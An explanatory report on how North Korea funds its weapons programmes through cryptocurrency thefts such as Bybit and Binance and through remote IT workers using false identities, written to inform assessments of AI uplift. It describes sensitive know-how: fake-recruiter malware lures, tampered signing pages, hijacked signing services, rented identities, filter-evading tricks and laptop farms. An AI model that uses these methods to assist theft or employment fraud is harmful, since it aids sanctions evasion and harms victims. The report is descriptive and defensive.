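# North Korean cyber theft as a revenue source for weapons programmes, and what it means for scoring AI uplift

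## North Korea's weapons programmes, the sanctions on them, and who monitors them

North Korea, or the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), builds nuclear weapons and long-range missiles in defiance of the UN Security Council. UN sanctions ban most of its exports, and it raises part of its foreign income illegally. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, and the FBI says they took about $6.3 billion from the trading platform Binance in October 2026. Its IT workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false or borrowed identities. UN experts, an eleven-state group called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) and firms that trace cryptocurrency all say the proceeds help pay for the weapons.

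If they are right, anything that makes such theft or fraud easier also indirectly makes the weapons easier to afford. AI systems may do this, so the people who assess their dangers have to decide whether help with cyber crime should also count as help with weapons. The answer depends on how good the evidence about the money is, and therefore on who collects it.

### The weapons

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017. It said the sixth was a hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion explosion. UN documents date that test to either 2 or 3 September because of the time difference between New York and Korea. North Korea first flew a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017 and launched a larger one, the Hwasong-15, on 28 November. It fired more than 120 ballistic missiles between 2006 and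 2017, according to the MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), and the Security Council responded with ten sanctions resolutions.

North Korea declared a pause on intercontinental missile launches in 2018 and ended it in 2022. Since then it has moved towards solid-fuelled missiles, which leave the factory ready to launch. Crews must fill a liquid-fuelled missile before firing it, which takes time and is visible from above. North Korea flew the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 three times in 2023 and its successor, the Hwasong-19, in 2024. The MSMT counts roughly 150 ballistic missile launches of all ranges from 2019 to April 2025.

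It records no seventh nuclear test in that time, but a good deal of work to make more bomb material. The small reactor at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, ran for most of 2024. *North Korea Keeps Evading UN Sanctions* (Kim, 2021) summarises a UN report that put the reactor's capacity at seven kilograms of plutonium a year. State media published photographs of the leader, Kim Jong Un, inspecting uranium enrichment sites in September 2024 and January 2025. He had ordered the mass production of tactical nuclear weapons in December 2022, and in August 2024 he announced 250 new launchers for front-line units.

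Much of this account relies on North Korea's own announcements. Outsiders can count launches and watch a reactor by satellite, but they cannot count warheads, and the claims about hypersonic missiles and miniature warheads come from state media. It is clearer that the country has gone from testing a few designs to trying to produce them in quantity, which requires a steady supply of parts.

### What the sanctions closed off

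By 2017 the Security Council was trying to cut off North Korea's ordinary income as well as its weapons technology. Resolution 2375, adopted on 11 September 2017, banned the country's textile exports and told all states to stop issuing work permits to North Koreans, except under contracts already signed. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017), Japan's representative put the loss from textiles at $800 million, and the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said that with the earlier bans on coal and other goods, 90% of the country's exports were now illegal. Both figures are supporters' claims from the night of the vote and depend on other states complying.

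Resolution 2397 followed in December, after the November missile launch. It extended the export ban to food, machinery, electrical equipment, stone, wood and ships, and ordered every state to send home, within 24 months, all North Koreans earning income on its territory. The Council took these measures because, according to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* (2017), money from exports and from workers abroad contributes to the nuclear and missile programmes. London Korean Links' summary, *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017), put the government's revenue from nearly 100,000 overseas workers at more than $500 million a year.

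The deadline for sending North Korean workers home passed in December 2019. The MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) still estimated between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, earning the state $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The headcount is uncertain, since the upper estimate is nearly three times the lower. But even the lower earnings figure is close to the estimate from before the ban, which suggests that the resolutions made this income illegal without ending it. IT workers posted to China or Russia fall under the same two resolutions as building labourers.

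Sanctions on imports explain why foreign money matters so much. Resolution 2397 also forbids anyone to sell North Korea industrial machinery, vehicles, iron, steel or other metals, but the country still buys abroad. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines weapons recovered from battlefields, found recently made foreign components in the remains of North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine. The MSMT takes this as a sign of purchases through third-party distributors. A foreign distributor has little use for North Korean won and wants hard currency, meaning money that foreign suppliers accept, such as dollars or yuan. He will probably charge extra for the legal risk. The state can pay its own miners, soldiers and engineers in won or rations. Hard currency may therefore cover only a modest share of the programmes' costs, but North Korea has no easy way to cover that share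 without it.

### The Panel of Experts

For fifteen years the main public evidence on North Korea's weapons programmes and the sanctions on them came from the Panel of Experts, which the UN Security Council created in June 2009, after the second nuclear test. It had seven members at first and eight from 2013. The UN Secretary-General appointed them, and the Council renewed their mandate every year. They worked under the Council's sanctions committee, which diplomats call the 1718 Committee after the first sanctions resolution. Each expert covered a field. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* lists among the 2018 members a French specialist in missile technology, a British coordinator who handled air transport, and a Russian responsible for customs and export controls.

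The Panel gathered information from governments, made its own enquiries, and wrote up the results with recommendations and the names of people or companies that the Committee might sanction. It published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. The report Kim describes followed a six-month investigation and made 29 recommendations. Some of its weightier findings rested on a single unnamed government, including a claim that North Korea and Iran were working together on long-range missiles. Iran answered that the Panel might have used fabricated data. The Panel was independent in its membership and in whom it answered to, but it depended on intelligence from others. That dependence is also a reason for caution about its widely repeated estimates that cyber operations bring in about 50% of North Korea's foreign currency and pay for about 40% of its weapons programmes.

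On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained (Associated Press, 2024). Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that the West was trying to "strangle" North Korea and that sanctions had proven irrelevant to restraining its nuclear programme. Bottollier-Depois (2024), in *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*, noted that the vote came weeks after the Panel had said it was investigating reported arms transfers between North Korea and Russia. The Panel closed on 30 April. The sanctions remain binding and the 1718 Committee still exists (Arms Control Association, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*), but the Committee no longer has investigators.

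### The team that replaced it

In October 2024, eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) by joint statement to continue the Panel's work. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. No UN resolution established the team, although people often assume one did. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026), for example, attributes the team's work to the United Nations. The members regard the team as second best to the Panel. Their *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* (UK government, October 2025) urged the Security Council to restore the Panel with its former strength and structure, and they repeated the request in September 2026.

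The MSMT has published three main reports, on military dealings with Russia (May 2025), cyber theft and IT workers (October 2025) and overseas labour (September 2026). The second, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), matters most for the financing question. It combines governments' own information with contributions from private companies, including the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis, Google's security firm Mandiant and the freelance job platform Upwork. The team expresses "high confidence" in the result.

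Readers outside those governments have limited grounds for sharing that confidence. Many footnotes give the source only as information from a participating state, so readers can't tell whether two findings rest on the same piece of intelligence. The Panel also relied on unnamed governments, presumably including some of these, but its members came from states with opposed interests. The MSMT consists of the United States and its allies and partners, so no Russian or Chinese experts review its drafts and question the evidence. The team did warn 35 countries in advance about the labour report, which gave them a chance to respond, but it decided what to print and included their replies only where these contained something new.

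In exchange, the public got far more detail. The cyber report gives the names, employers and payment accounts of individual North Koreans and of the foreigners who help them. It identifies fifteen Chinese banks whose cards a single North Korean bank official used, and its annexes list cryptocurrency addresses. People who do not trust the team can check some of this themselves, because anyone can look up an address's transactions on a public ledger, although the ledger does not show who controls the address. Two governments outside the eleven on the team also found the report's leads worth following. According to Greig, Argentina opened an investigation into a woman the report names as a payments broker, and Pakistan brought a case against an alleged forger, though neither action is a conviction.

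North Korea rejects both the monitoring and the sanctions. In September 2026, after the labour report, its foreign ministry accused the MSMT of fabrication. Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, reports that the ministry called the team a US-backed "ghost group". The statement, as quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*, accuses the MSMT of habitually calling legal things illegal. It describes exchanges with other countries as treaty rights that third parties may not investigate, and denies the legitimacy of the UN resolutions. At the end of October, the ministry said that sanctions were "futile" and would not change the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as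 'strategic failure'* (2026).

The complaint about standing has some merit, since the MSMT represents only its members. The legal argument is weaker, because Security Council sanctions bind all UN members, including North Korea, and the UN Charter ranks obligations under it above those in other treaties. States also don't need a mandate to publish what they know. The quoted passages defend sending workers abroad as legitimate, which weakens any denial that North Korea sent them. None of this shows that the MSMT's figures are correct, and each figure needs to be checked separately.

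### Terms for following the money

Cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a shared public ledger, called a blockchain, that no bank controls. Bitcoin and ether are the best-known kinds. If Ana sends Ben one bitcoin, every copy of the ledger shows one bitcoin less at her address and one more at his. The ledger shows addresses and amounts but no names, and no bank can reverse the payment.

A wallet is the software or device a person uses to control the coins at one or more addresses, though people often use the word for the address itself. One person may have many wallets. According to the MSMT, the accounts that the United States froze in the case of Kim Sang Man, who represented a North Korean IT company in Vladivostok, included two Bitcoin wallets, two Ethereum wallets and one each for Tether and USD Coin.

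A private key is a long secret number that authorises transfers of coins out of an address. The network checks the key without checking who is using it. If someone writes the key to five ether on a slip of paper, a visitor who photographs the slip can move the ether from another continent that evening, and the owner's copy of the key will no longer give access to it.

An exchange is a company where customers trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other coins. Binance and Bybit are large exchanges. Many customers leave their coins with the exchange, which holds the private keys for them, so one successful intrusion can reach many people's savings. North Korean hackers took about $1.4 billion from Bybit in February 2025.

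Bitcoin can lose a fifth of its value in a few weeks, which makes it awkward for paying invoices. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed against an ordinary currency, usually at one dollar per coin, so a seller can expect a payment to hold its value. The main examples are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. The MSMT reports that North Korean officials have used a stablecoin in deals for military equipment and copper. The drawback for them is that an issuer can freeze coins, as PayPal says it can with its own stablecoin.

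### Terms for judging AI

AI uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than without it. Suppose a team of IT workers wins four contracts a month with translation software and stock cover letters, and six once a chatbot writes the applications. The uplift is two contracts a month. The figure without AI is usually the harder one to establish, because it requires estimating how the team would have done without the chatbot, and North Korea's hackers were already experienced at theft long before they had chatbots.

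A threat model is an explicit account of who would cause a harm, by what steps, and with what result. For example, hackers from the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, trick an engineer at a cryptocurrency exchange into running their code, gain control of the exchange's private keys, and pass the coins to a broker who pays in yuan. An analyst may end the model there, with the exchange robbed, or extend it to the purchase of missile parts. The hackers do the same things in both versions, but an AI system that helped them counts as having helped a weapons programme only in the second.

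A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For example, a company might allow only vetted customers to use its model once the model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Because this rule concerns what the model can do, the company can write it and test whether the model has reached the threshold without considering how a thief would spend the money.

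## How the cryptocurrency thefts are carried out

Nobody can guess a private key, so North Korean hackers take over a person or a machine that can already authorise transfers. According to published accounts, the large thefts mostly follow the same five stages. The hackers choose a target company, win an employee's trust, use that employee's computer to enter the company's systems, learn how the company approves transfers, and trigger an approved transfer to their own address.

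### From banks to exchanges and their suppliers

North Korean hackers used similar methods on banks before they turned to cryptocurrency. In February 2016 they stole $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh, a theft the MSMT attributes to a hacking group inside the Reconnaissance General Bureau. From inside the central bank's computers, the hackers sent payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to instruct one another to make payments. The orders went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its dollars. They looked genuine, and the New York bank carried out a few of them. The orders came to nearly $1 billion in all, but most of the money never left because other bankers had a chance to query or block the payments.

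A cryptocurrency transfer does not pass through other bankers. The MSMT dates the shift from banks to cryptocurrency to about 2017, when sanctions were tightening, North Korea's economy was getting worse, and the cryptocurrency industry was growing faster than its security. By then the Bureau had formed a special team to steal cryptocurrency, encouraged by other units' success in stealing from banks. Exchanges were the first obvious targets because they hold many customers' coins under a few keys.

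Hackers have also stolen from cross-chain bridges, which let people move value from one blockchain to another by locking their coins on the first and issuing matching tokens on the second. The locked coins pile up in one place. The Ronin bridge served players of an online game called Axie Infinity, and a withdrawal needed approval from any five of its nine validators, the computers that checked withdrawals. In March 2022 hackers got control of five and took about $620 million, which the FBI blamed on North Korea. Four of the five belonged to the game's maker, Sky Mavis, whose systems the hackers had entered through an employee. The fifth belonged to another organisation that had once let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and nobody had cancelled the permission, so the hackers could get all five approvals through one company.

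Since at least mid-2024, the hackers have also targeted the firms that supply exchanges with wallet software or hold their keys. Exchanges hire these firms as an extra layer of protection, so a hacker who breaches one may get past several safeguards at once. The MSMT considers the 2023 intrusion at 3CX, a maker of phone and chat software, a forerunner of these attacks. Hackers entered 3CX through another company's tainted program, then put their own code into 3CX's software, which delivered it to 3CX's customers.

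The Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost about $308 million this way in May 2024. Some months earlier, a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn had sent a "pre-interview test" to an employee of Ginco, the exchange's wallet supplier. The hackers used the employee's computer to reach Ginco's network, where they altered DMM Bitcoin's transfer requests. The exchange announced in December that it would close.

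Two months after DMM Bitcoin's loss, hackers stole about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX. It is less clear in this case whose systems they compromised. Moving the funds required four signatures, three from WazirX and one from Liminal, a firm that helped to guard them. Investigators found no sign of tampering on the three WazirX devices. The MSMT counts Liminal among the suppliers that the hackers compromised, but Liminal has disputed WazirX's accusations. The MSMT's account offers only researchers' speculation about how someone altered the request that the signers saw.

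### TraderTraitor

The FBI, the US Treasury and the American cybersecurity agency CISA introduced the name TraderTraitor in an April 2022 joint warning to cryptocurrency companies. Security firms call the same hackers Jade Sleet, UNC4899 or Slow Pisces (The Free Press Journal, *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*, 2026). Strictly, the FBI applies the name to a pattern of activity, but the MSMT places the people behind it in the 110 Research Institute, part of the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

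According to the MSMT, TraderTraitor and a second group, CryptoCore, grew out of the Bureau's original cryptocurrency unit. They are two of the institute's four groups, which the MSMT collectively calls the "Lazarus Group". Journalists often use that label for almost any North Korean hacker, so someone who reads that "Lazarus" robbed a company may learn little more than that the hackers were North Korean.

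TraderTraitor accounts for about $2.58 billion of the $2.84 billion that the MSMT attributes to North Korean thieves between January 2024 and September 2025. More than half of TraderTraitor's total came from Bybit, but even without that theft the group took over $1.1 billion, far more than any other group.

### Finding someone to deceive

The hackers can choose a target mostly from public information. Anyone can look up the balance of a large wallet on the public ledger, and employees often list their employer and job on networking sites. The hackers then need to learn which employee can lead them to the people and machines that approve transfers.

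One method is to contact many people. During 2024, CryptoCore's hackers posed as recruiters and contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in over a dozen countries. Employees of M2 Exchange, Ripio and Alex Lab ran the "skills test" the hackers sent, and all three companies lost money. Early in 2025, the same group took over the email account of an Indian gaming company's chief executive and wrote to more than 250 people in his name over the following month.

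Other approaches take more research. Before stealing $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital in October 2024, a hacker wrote to one of its developers, posing as a trusted former contractor. He said he was moving into a new line of work and asked for comments on a document, which came from a close copy of the real contractor's website. In 2022, according to a Microsoft account retold by the MSMT, hackers set up a chat group of three apparent employees, two of which were fake profiles using the identities of real staff at the exchange OKX. The hackers discussed trading fees knowledgeably for a while before sending an infected spreadsheet.

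The thieves often use fake job interviews, because programmers who apply for jobs expect strangers to contact them and expect to run unfamiliar code as a test. These applicants also have good reason not to tell their employer, so the company's security staff may never hear about it. The method has since spread beyond programmers. A campaign that researchers discovered in February 2025 used fake interview websites to target mainly business managers and other non-technical staff.

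### Bybit: the signers saw a false request

Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a cold wallet, which stays offline except when the owner moves funds. Several authorised employees had to sign each transfer, using a web page run by a supplier called Safe{Wallet}. Requiring several signatures should have stopped a single dishonest or careless employee from emptying the wallet.

The hackers started with Safe{Wallet}. On 4 February 2025, one of its developers downloaded a software project that looked like a stock-market simulator, and the code gave the hackers control of the developer's laptop. The company said very few employees had such extensive access. The MSMT thinks the hackers probably made contact by posing as recruiters with a pre-employment test, which would match their usual practice. The Hacker News' *Safe{Wallet} Confirms North Korean TraderTraitor Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in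 Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that they deleted their malicious software and the laptop's command history, and neither account calls its explanation of how they made contact more than "likely".

Safe{Wallet} ran its service on Amazon's cloud, where the developer was already logged in. The hackers took over the open session and so avoided the second identity check that a new login would have required. They worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid standing out. They studied the system for about two weeks, and between 19 and 21 February they changed the page customers used to approve transfers.

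On 21 February, Bybit's staff signed what looked like a routine request to move funds between the company's own wallets. The page showed them that transfer but passed different data to be signed. Bybit's cold wallet was governed by a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that sets the rules for moving the coins. The staff had approved a change that gave control of this program to the hackers, who could then move the coins without any more signatures from Bybit's staff.

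The hackers did not need to break into Bybit's own computers. The signers saw a web page that described the transaction as a routine transfer, but the data they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet. Their signatures were genuine, and more of them would not have helped much, because every signer relied on the same page. To catch the fraud, someone would have had to check the data itself by a separate route, and the data is hard for a person to read.

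Bybit lost about $1.46 billion, which some sources round to $1.4 billion and others to $1.5 billion. The public account comes mainly from Safe{Wallet}, the Mandiant investigators it hired, and the governments in the MSMT. Bybit has since completed its own review but will not publish all of it. Its chief technology officer, Rockman Zhang, said that more technical detail could help attackers, including those who had just robbed Binance (EconoTimes, *Bybit Completes About $1.4 Billion Hack Review, Keeps Findings Private*, 2026).

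### Binance: three engineers and a signing service

On the day of the theft, Binance said hackers might have compromised one engineer's laptop. A day later it said there had been other points of entry. In its initial incident report, published on 3 November 2026, it described events involving three engineers over almost five months.

The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer who helped run its wallet systems searched online for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered version of another program he needed for it. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that the hackers had bought an advertisement to place their version above the real one in the search results (The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, 2026). Binance's security staff noticed, replaced the computer and changed his passwords, but by then the hackers had learned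 what he did and who his colleagues were.

In September someone calling himself a project director contacted a second engineer on a genuine job site, where the engineer's profile mentioned Binance. A supposed human resources officer interviewed him by live video and shared a social media account full of personal photographs and videos. He was then interviewed over a chat app by the "chief executive" of a company that did not exist. Towards the end, he was told to download a coding assignment, which he did on his work computer. Binance's security software missed the malicious code. According to The Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?*, Binance found the deception more convincing than any it had seen before.

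The hackers now controlled a computer inside Binance, but its owner did not run the wallets. On 20 October they used it, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take over the computers of two engineers who worked on the wallets. One was the man they had deceived in June, whose new computer held a stored permission to launch software on Binance's servers. That permission gave the hackers a way to reach the system that approved transfers.

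A large exchange uses an automatic signing service to pay out customers' withdrawals, because staff cannot sign each one. The payments come from hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet. The service checks each request against the company's rules and then signs it with the wallet's key. Whoever controls the service can therefore spend the coins without seeing the key, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) points out. This explains how Binance could lose $6.3 billion and still report no sign of a leaked private key.

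On 29 October the hackers logged in to the third engineer's computer with the first engineer's credentials and launched their program. Gândul's *Culisele jafului cripto de 6,3 miliarde $* (2026), a Romanian account of Binance's report, puts this work between 17:15 and 19:56. If those times are in UTC, the transfers started nine minutes later.

Public ledgers record the rest almost minute by minute. At 20:05 UTC, five Binance wallets began sending out the cryptocurrency XRP, and by 20:09 about 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, had gone to a single address. Bitcoin worth $1.47 billion left at 20:20, and funds from the largest Ethereum wallet followed at 20:24. On Ethereum, the hackers used a feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program. They delegated those powers to their own program, and had prepared 50 authorisations in advance.

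Most of the $6.3 billion left within 20 minutes, but the last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. Binance had suspended withdrawals in the meantime, but this could not stop every transfer because the hackers were bypassing the normal withdrawal process. Binance also had to devise new procedures to cancel the powers they had obtained. Issuers and other firms froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

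The theft was embarrassing partly because it came after warnings. Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, had warned in September 2025 that North Korean hackers pose as both job candidates and employers (ABP Live's *North Korean Hackers Are Sneaking Into Crypto Firms With Fake CVs* (2025)). The company also says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, many of which used the same tricks. If so, the attackers failed far more often than they succeeded, but those failures hardly mattered.

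### What is still preliminary about Binance

Public ledgers record the transfers, their times and the addresses involved, and these records are unlikely to change. Estimates of the total still differ slightly. Binance puts its loss at $6.34 billion, while the tracing firm TRM Labs found $6.36 billion on ten blockchains and another tracing firm, Elliptic, found $6.43 billion on eleven. Some of the difference may come from how they priced the coins.

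So far, Binance is the only source for what happened inside the company. That includes the link between the June download and the September interview, and the route through the signing service, which Binance calls a preliminary finding. TRM's evidence from the ledgers supports the signing-service finding. The hackers could have carried out the Ethereum theft by tricking someone into one bad approval, but they also emptied wallets on nine other blockchains with ordinary signed transfers, which suggests that the signing system was signing transfers for them.

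The role of the internal AI tool is the least clear part of the attack. Binance refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling", while ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes a flaw in the tool. The tool may have had a serious weakness, or it may simply have been one more program that accepted requests from the engineer's computer. Either way, the AI belonged to the victim, so its compromise doesn't show whether the hackers used AI of their own.

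Zhao, who now comments as a shareholder, thinks the public version is too simple. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes him describing a "prolonged multi month/year attack targeting hundreds of employees and systems". If so, the three engineers were the few targets who fell for it. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that by 24 November Binance had engaged three outside firms, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its security procedures. No final account of the theft seems to have been published yet.

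### How much skill it takes

Winning an employee's trust takes research, patience and good acting, but very little computing skill. Getting into the first computer also takes less technical skill than victims tend to suggest. Binance described the code that infected its engineer's machine as "0-day malware", which suggests a previously unknown flaw. The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected that there is no such thing as 0-day malware. On his reading, two employees had let someone talk them into running a harmful program, and the security software had failed to spot it.

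The technical work becomes harder after that. The hackers have to move between machines undetected and understand an approval system designed to resist them. At Binance they also had to write a program that would empty a wallet correctly the first time. They tested an early version on two wallets and rehearsed the final one on a third about four hours before the theft.

The last stage of a theft doesn't always require deceiving someone. In the Bybit theft, the hackers first deceived a developer at Safe{Wallet} and then had to fool Bybit's own staff at the moment of signing, using a false page that took considerable skill to build. At Binance, no person approved the transfers, so the hackers didn't have to deceive anyone at that stage.

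Comparing the groups suggests that this later skill largely determines how much they steal. CryptoCore targets a very large number of people with the same fake recruiter stories as TraderTraitor, but the MSMT rates it as somewhat less sophisticated. The thefts listed under its name from January 2024 to September 2025 total about $82 million, roughly a thirtieth of TraderTraitor's total. North Korean IT workers hired by a company don't need to break in, because the company gives them access. The ten thefts the MSMT lists under their name raised about $23 million, though the comparison is rough because their employers were mostly small projects with less to steal. Still, only TraderTraitor has taken a billion dollars from a well-guarded wallet, although several North Korean groups seem able to fool employees.

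### How investigators decide who did it

Investigators have three main kinds of evidence for identifying the thieves. The ledger shows where the thieves got the small sums they needed to pay transaction fees, and where the stolen coins went. If coins from a new theft end up at an address that handled coins from an old one, the same people were probably involved in both. Infected computers may contain malicious code, or connect to servers, that investigators recognise from earlier cases. Governments also have secret intelligence.

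A detail from the Bybit theft suggests what that intelligence may include. The MSMT reports, citing one member state, that a TraderTraitor hacker examined the target address earlier in the month of the theft. A blockchain ledger does not record who looks at an address, so someone was probably watching the hackers' own computers or accounts. A government that can do this has good reason not to publish how.

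Investigators now attribute these thefts very quickly. American and Japanese authorities took about seven months to name TraderTraitor for the DMM Bitcoin theft. The FBI named the group five days after the Bybit theft and two days after the Binance theft. The tracing firms TRM and Chainalysis named it within a day of the Binance theft, before Binance had mentioned a job interview.

TRM expressed "high confidence", citing evidence both on and off the ledgers. Its published evidence consists of similarities to earlier thefts, which Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* summarises. The attackers funded a working wallet with small withdrawals from Tornado Cash, a service that pools coins to hide their origin. They prepared well before the theft, obtaining signatures in advance and then using them in one burst. TRM saw the same features at Bybit and at KelpDAO,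 a cryptocurrency investment service robbed in April 2026. Its published comparison does not rely on the thefts from the trading platform Drift that same month or from the exchange Bitget in September. TRM also noted that the thieves moved the Binance money through large trades and loans, whereas after Bybit they had relied mainly on bridges.

A determined sceptic could dismiss these resemblances, because accounts of the Bybit theft had been public for more than a year and a half and another capable group could have copied it. The FBI's alert adds little evidence. According to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026), it states that North Korea was responsible and lists 628 addresses for companies to block. The addresses help people trace the money but do not show who controls it. The FBI and the tracing firms often share information, so it is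 also unclear how independently they reached their conclusions.

Binance's later account of the fake interview adds some evidence that North Korea was responsible, because it fits North Korean practice and became public only after the attribution. It is weak evidence by itself, since other criminals also use fake interviews. Binance has not linked the breach to either of the two best-known North Korean campaigns of this kind, and it refers to the FBI on who was responsible.

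North Korea denies any part in the theft. Kim Jong Un's sister called the FBI's claim a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* quotes Pyongyang calling it "preposterous nonsense". The denial is weak evidence, since North Korea would probably issue one whether or not its hackers were responsible.

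North Korea remains the most likely culprit. The FBI and two tracing firms agree, the method is consistent with North Korea's, and few other groups have shown they can carry out a theft on this scale. But there is less public evidence against it than in the Bybit theft, where Safe{Wallet} and Mandiant described what they found on the developer's laptop. Mandiant is now also working for Binance and is well placed to compare the two intrusions, but Binance hired it to review security procedures and may not ask it to identify the thieves.

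## How remote IT workers earn money under false identities

North Korea also earns money from IT workers who do real work for foreign employers and clients, such as writing software, building websites or drawing animation. Their wages are tiny compared with the proceeds of a theft like the one at Bybit, but they can arrive every month.

In its cyber report, the MSMT estimated that only 1,000 to 2,000 of these workers were outside North Korea in early 2025. It put 1,000 to 1,500 of them in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, 20 to 40 in Laos and a few in Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania, but gave no number for Cambodia. It estimated that another 450 to 1,200 worked from inside North Korea. In 2023, the Panel of Experts had estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were overseas. The number may have fallen as workers went home, but the MSMT also calls its count conservative.

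The tens of thousands of North Koreans who do manual work abroad are a separate group. In early 2025, Russian companies had contracts for more than 40,000 North Korean workers, but the MSMT thought only 350 to 1,800 IT workers might arrive that year.

IT workers operate in teams, each with a manager who provides identities and payment accounts and makes sure the workers meet a monthly quota. The MSMT divides what they do into three phases: establishing a persona, applying for work and receiving the funds.

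### Establishing a persona

A worker first needs a name, a face, documents and online accounts that all match. Some workers make these themselves. At Kyonghung, a company in the Chinese border city of Dandong, workers paste their own photos onto pictures of Chinese identity cards, then find each card's real owner on LinkedIn and copy that person's work history. Others take a computer-generated face from a website and use a temporary phone number that requires no SIM card. Gmail ignores dots in an address, so a worker can use one inbox for several identities.

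A real person's identity is more useful than an invented one because it can pass a check against official records. According to a private company that contributed to the MSMT's report, brokers in Ukraine sell a standard package for $120 to $160. It includes verified accounts on freelance platforms, LinkedIn, Payoneer and PayPal, and the broker usually also provides remote access to a local computer. The brokers look for people who urgently need money and pay them for their documents. Some trainers teach Ukrainians to rent out laptops for "passive income" and tell them the clients are Chinese. The MSMT suspects that North Koreans like Ukrainian identities partly because Western companies may want to give Ukrainians work during the war.

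Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv supported at least 300 IT workers, according to the MSMT. After Polish police arrested him in 2024, some workers lost jobs at American companies because they could no longer reach the laptops he managed in the United States. An American court later sentenced him to 60 months in prison, and he agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

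Freelance platforms have a better chance than employers of catching a false persona at this point, because they can compare many accounts. In IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (July 2026), several governments jointly advise platforms to look for accounts that share an identity document or internet address, and for payment accounts in a different name. Rented identities get past some of these checks because the document is genuine and the broker supplies a home internet connection. Trainers also advise paying the identity's owner every month in case the platform verifies him again.

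### Applying for work

Workers apply directly for remote jobs, bid for projects on platforms such as Upwork and Freelancer, or approach clients on LinkedIn, Discord and Telegram. A record of small completed projects helps them win larger ones. After gaining a client's trust, a worker may suggest moving to Telegram, which he spells "t3l3gm" to avoid the platform's filters. In late 2024 one worker ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States and used some of them as references for others.

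Many of the workers are good at the job. One member of a team in Laos posed as a Ukrainian and probably earned more than €200,000 from a European manufacturer in about a year. Developers from the same team freelanced for an American software company for eight years. Another member reached a senior position at an American start-up and passed up to $250,000 worth of its work to other North Koreans. Researchers who found a misconfigured North Korean server learned that workers had been doing animation work for companies including Amazon and HBO Max. Others do less well. One American client dismissed a member of the Laos team for missing deadlines.

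The joint alert lists several warning signs for employers. An applicant may refuse video calls, charge unusually little or ask for cryptocurrency. His face may not match his identity document, or different people may seem to answer at different times of day, because teams share accounts. Clumsy language used to be another clue, but translation services and language models have made it less reliable. Workers increasingly pay other people to attend interviews for them, so the person an employer sees on a live video call may never do the job.

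These workers often come through staffing agencies or contractors, which can make the deception easier because the company that uses their work may never have checked them itself. In July 2026 the FBI discovered a North Korean IT worker at an American federal agency. Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026) cites experts who think he was a contractor, because federal employees go through extensive background checks.

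### Laptop farms

Companies usually send a new remote employee a laptop. A North Korean worker who asked for it to be sent to China would probably lose the job, so he gives the address of a facilitator in the United States. The facilitator connects the laptop to his home internet and installs a program that lets the worker control it from abroad. The employer sees the laptop connecting from an American home. A house or office where a facilitator keeps several of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

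Some facilitators use a KVM switch, a device that plugs into the laptop in place of a keyboard, screen and mouse and lets someone operate the laptop over the internet. The facilitator then doesn't need to install a remote-control program, which leaves less for the company's security software to detect.

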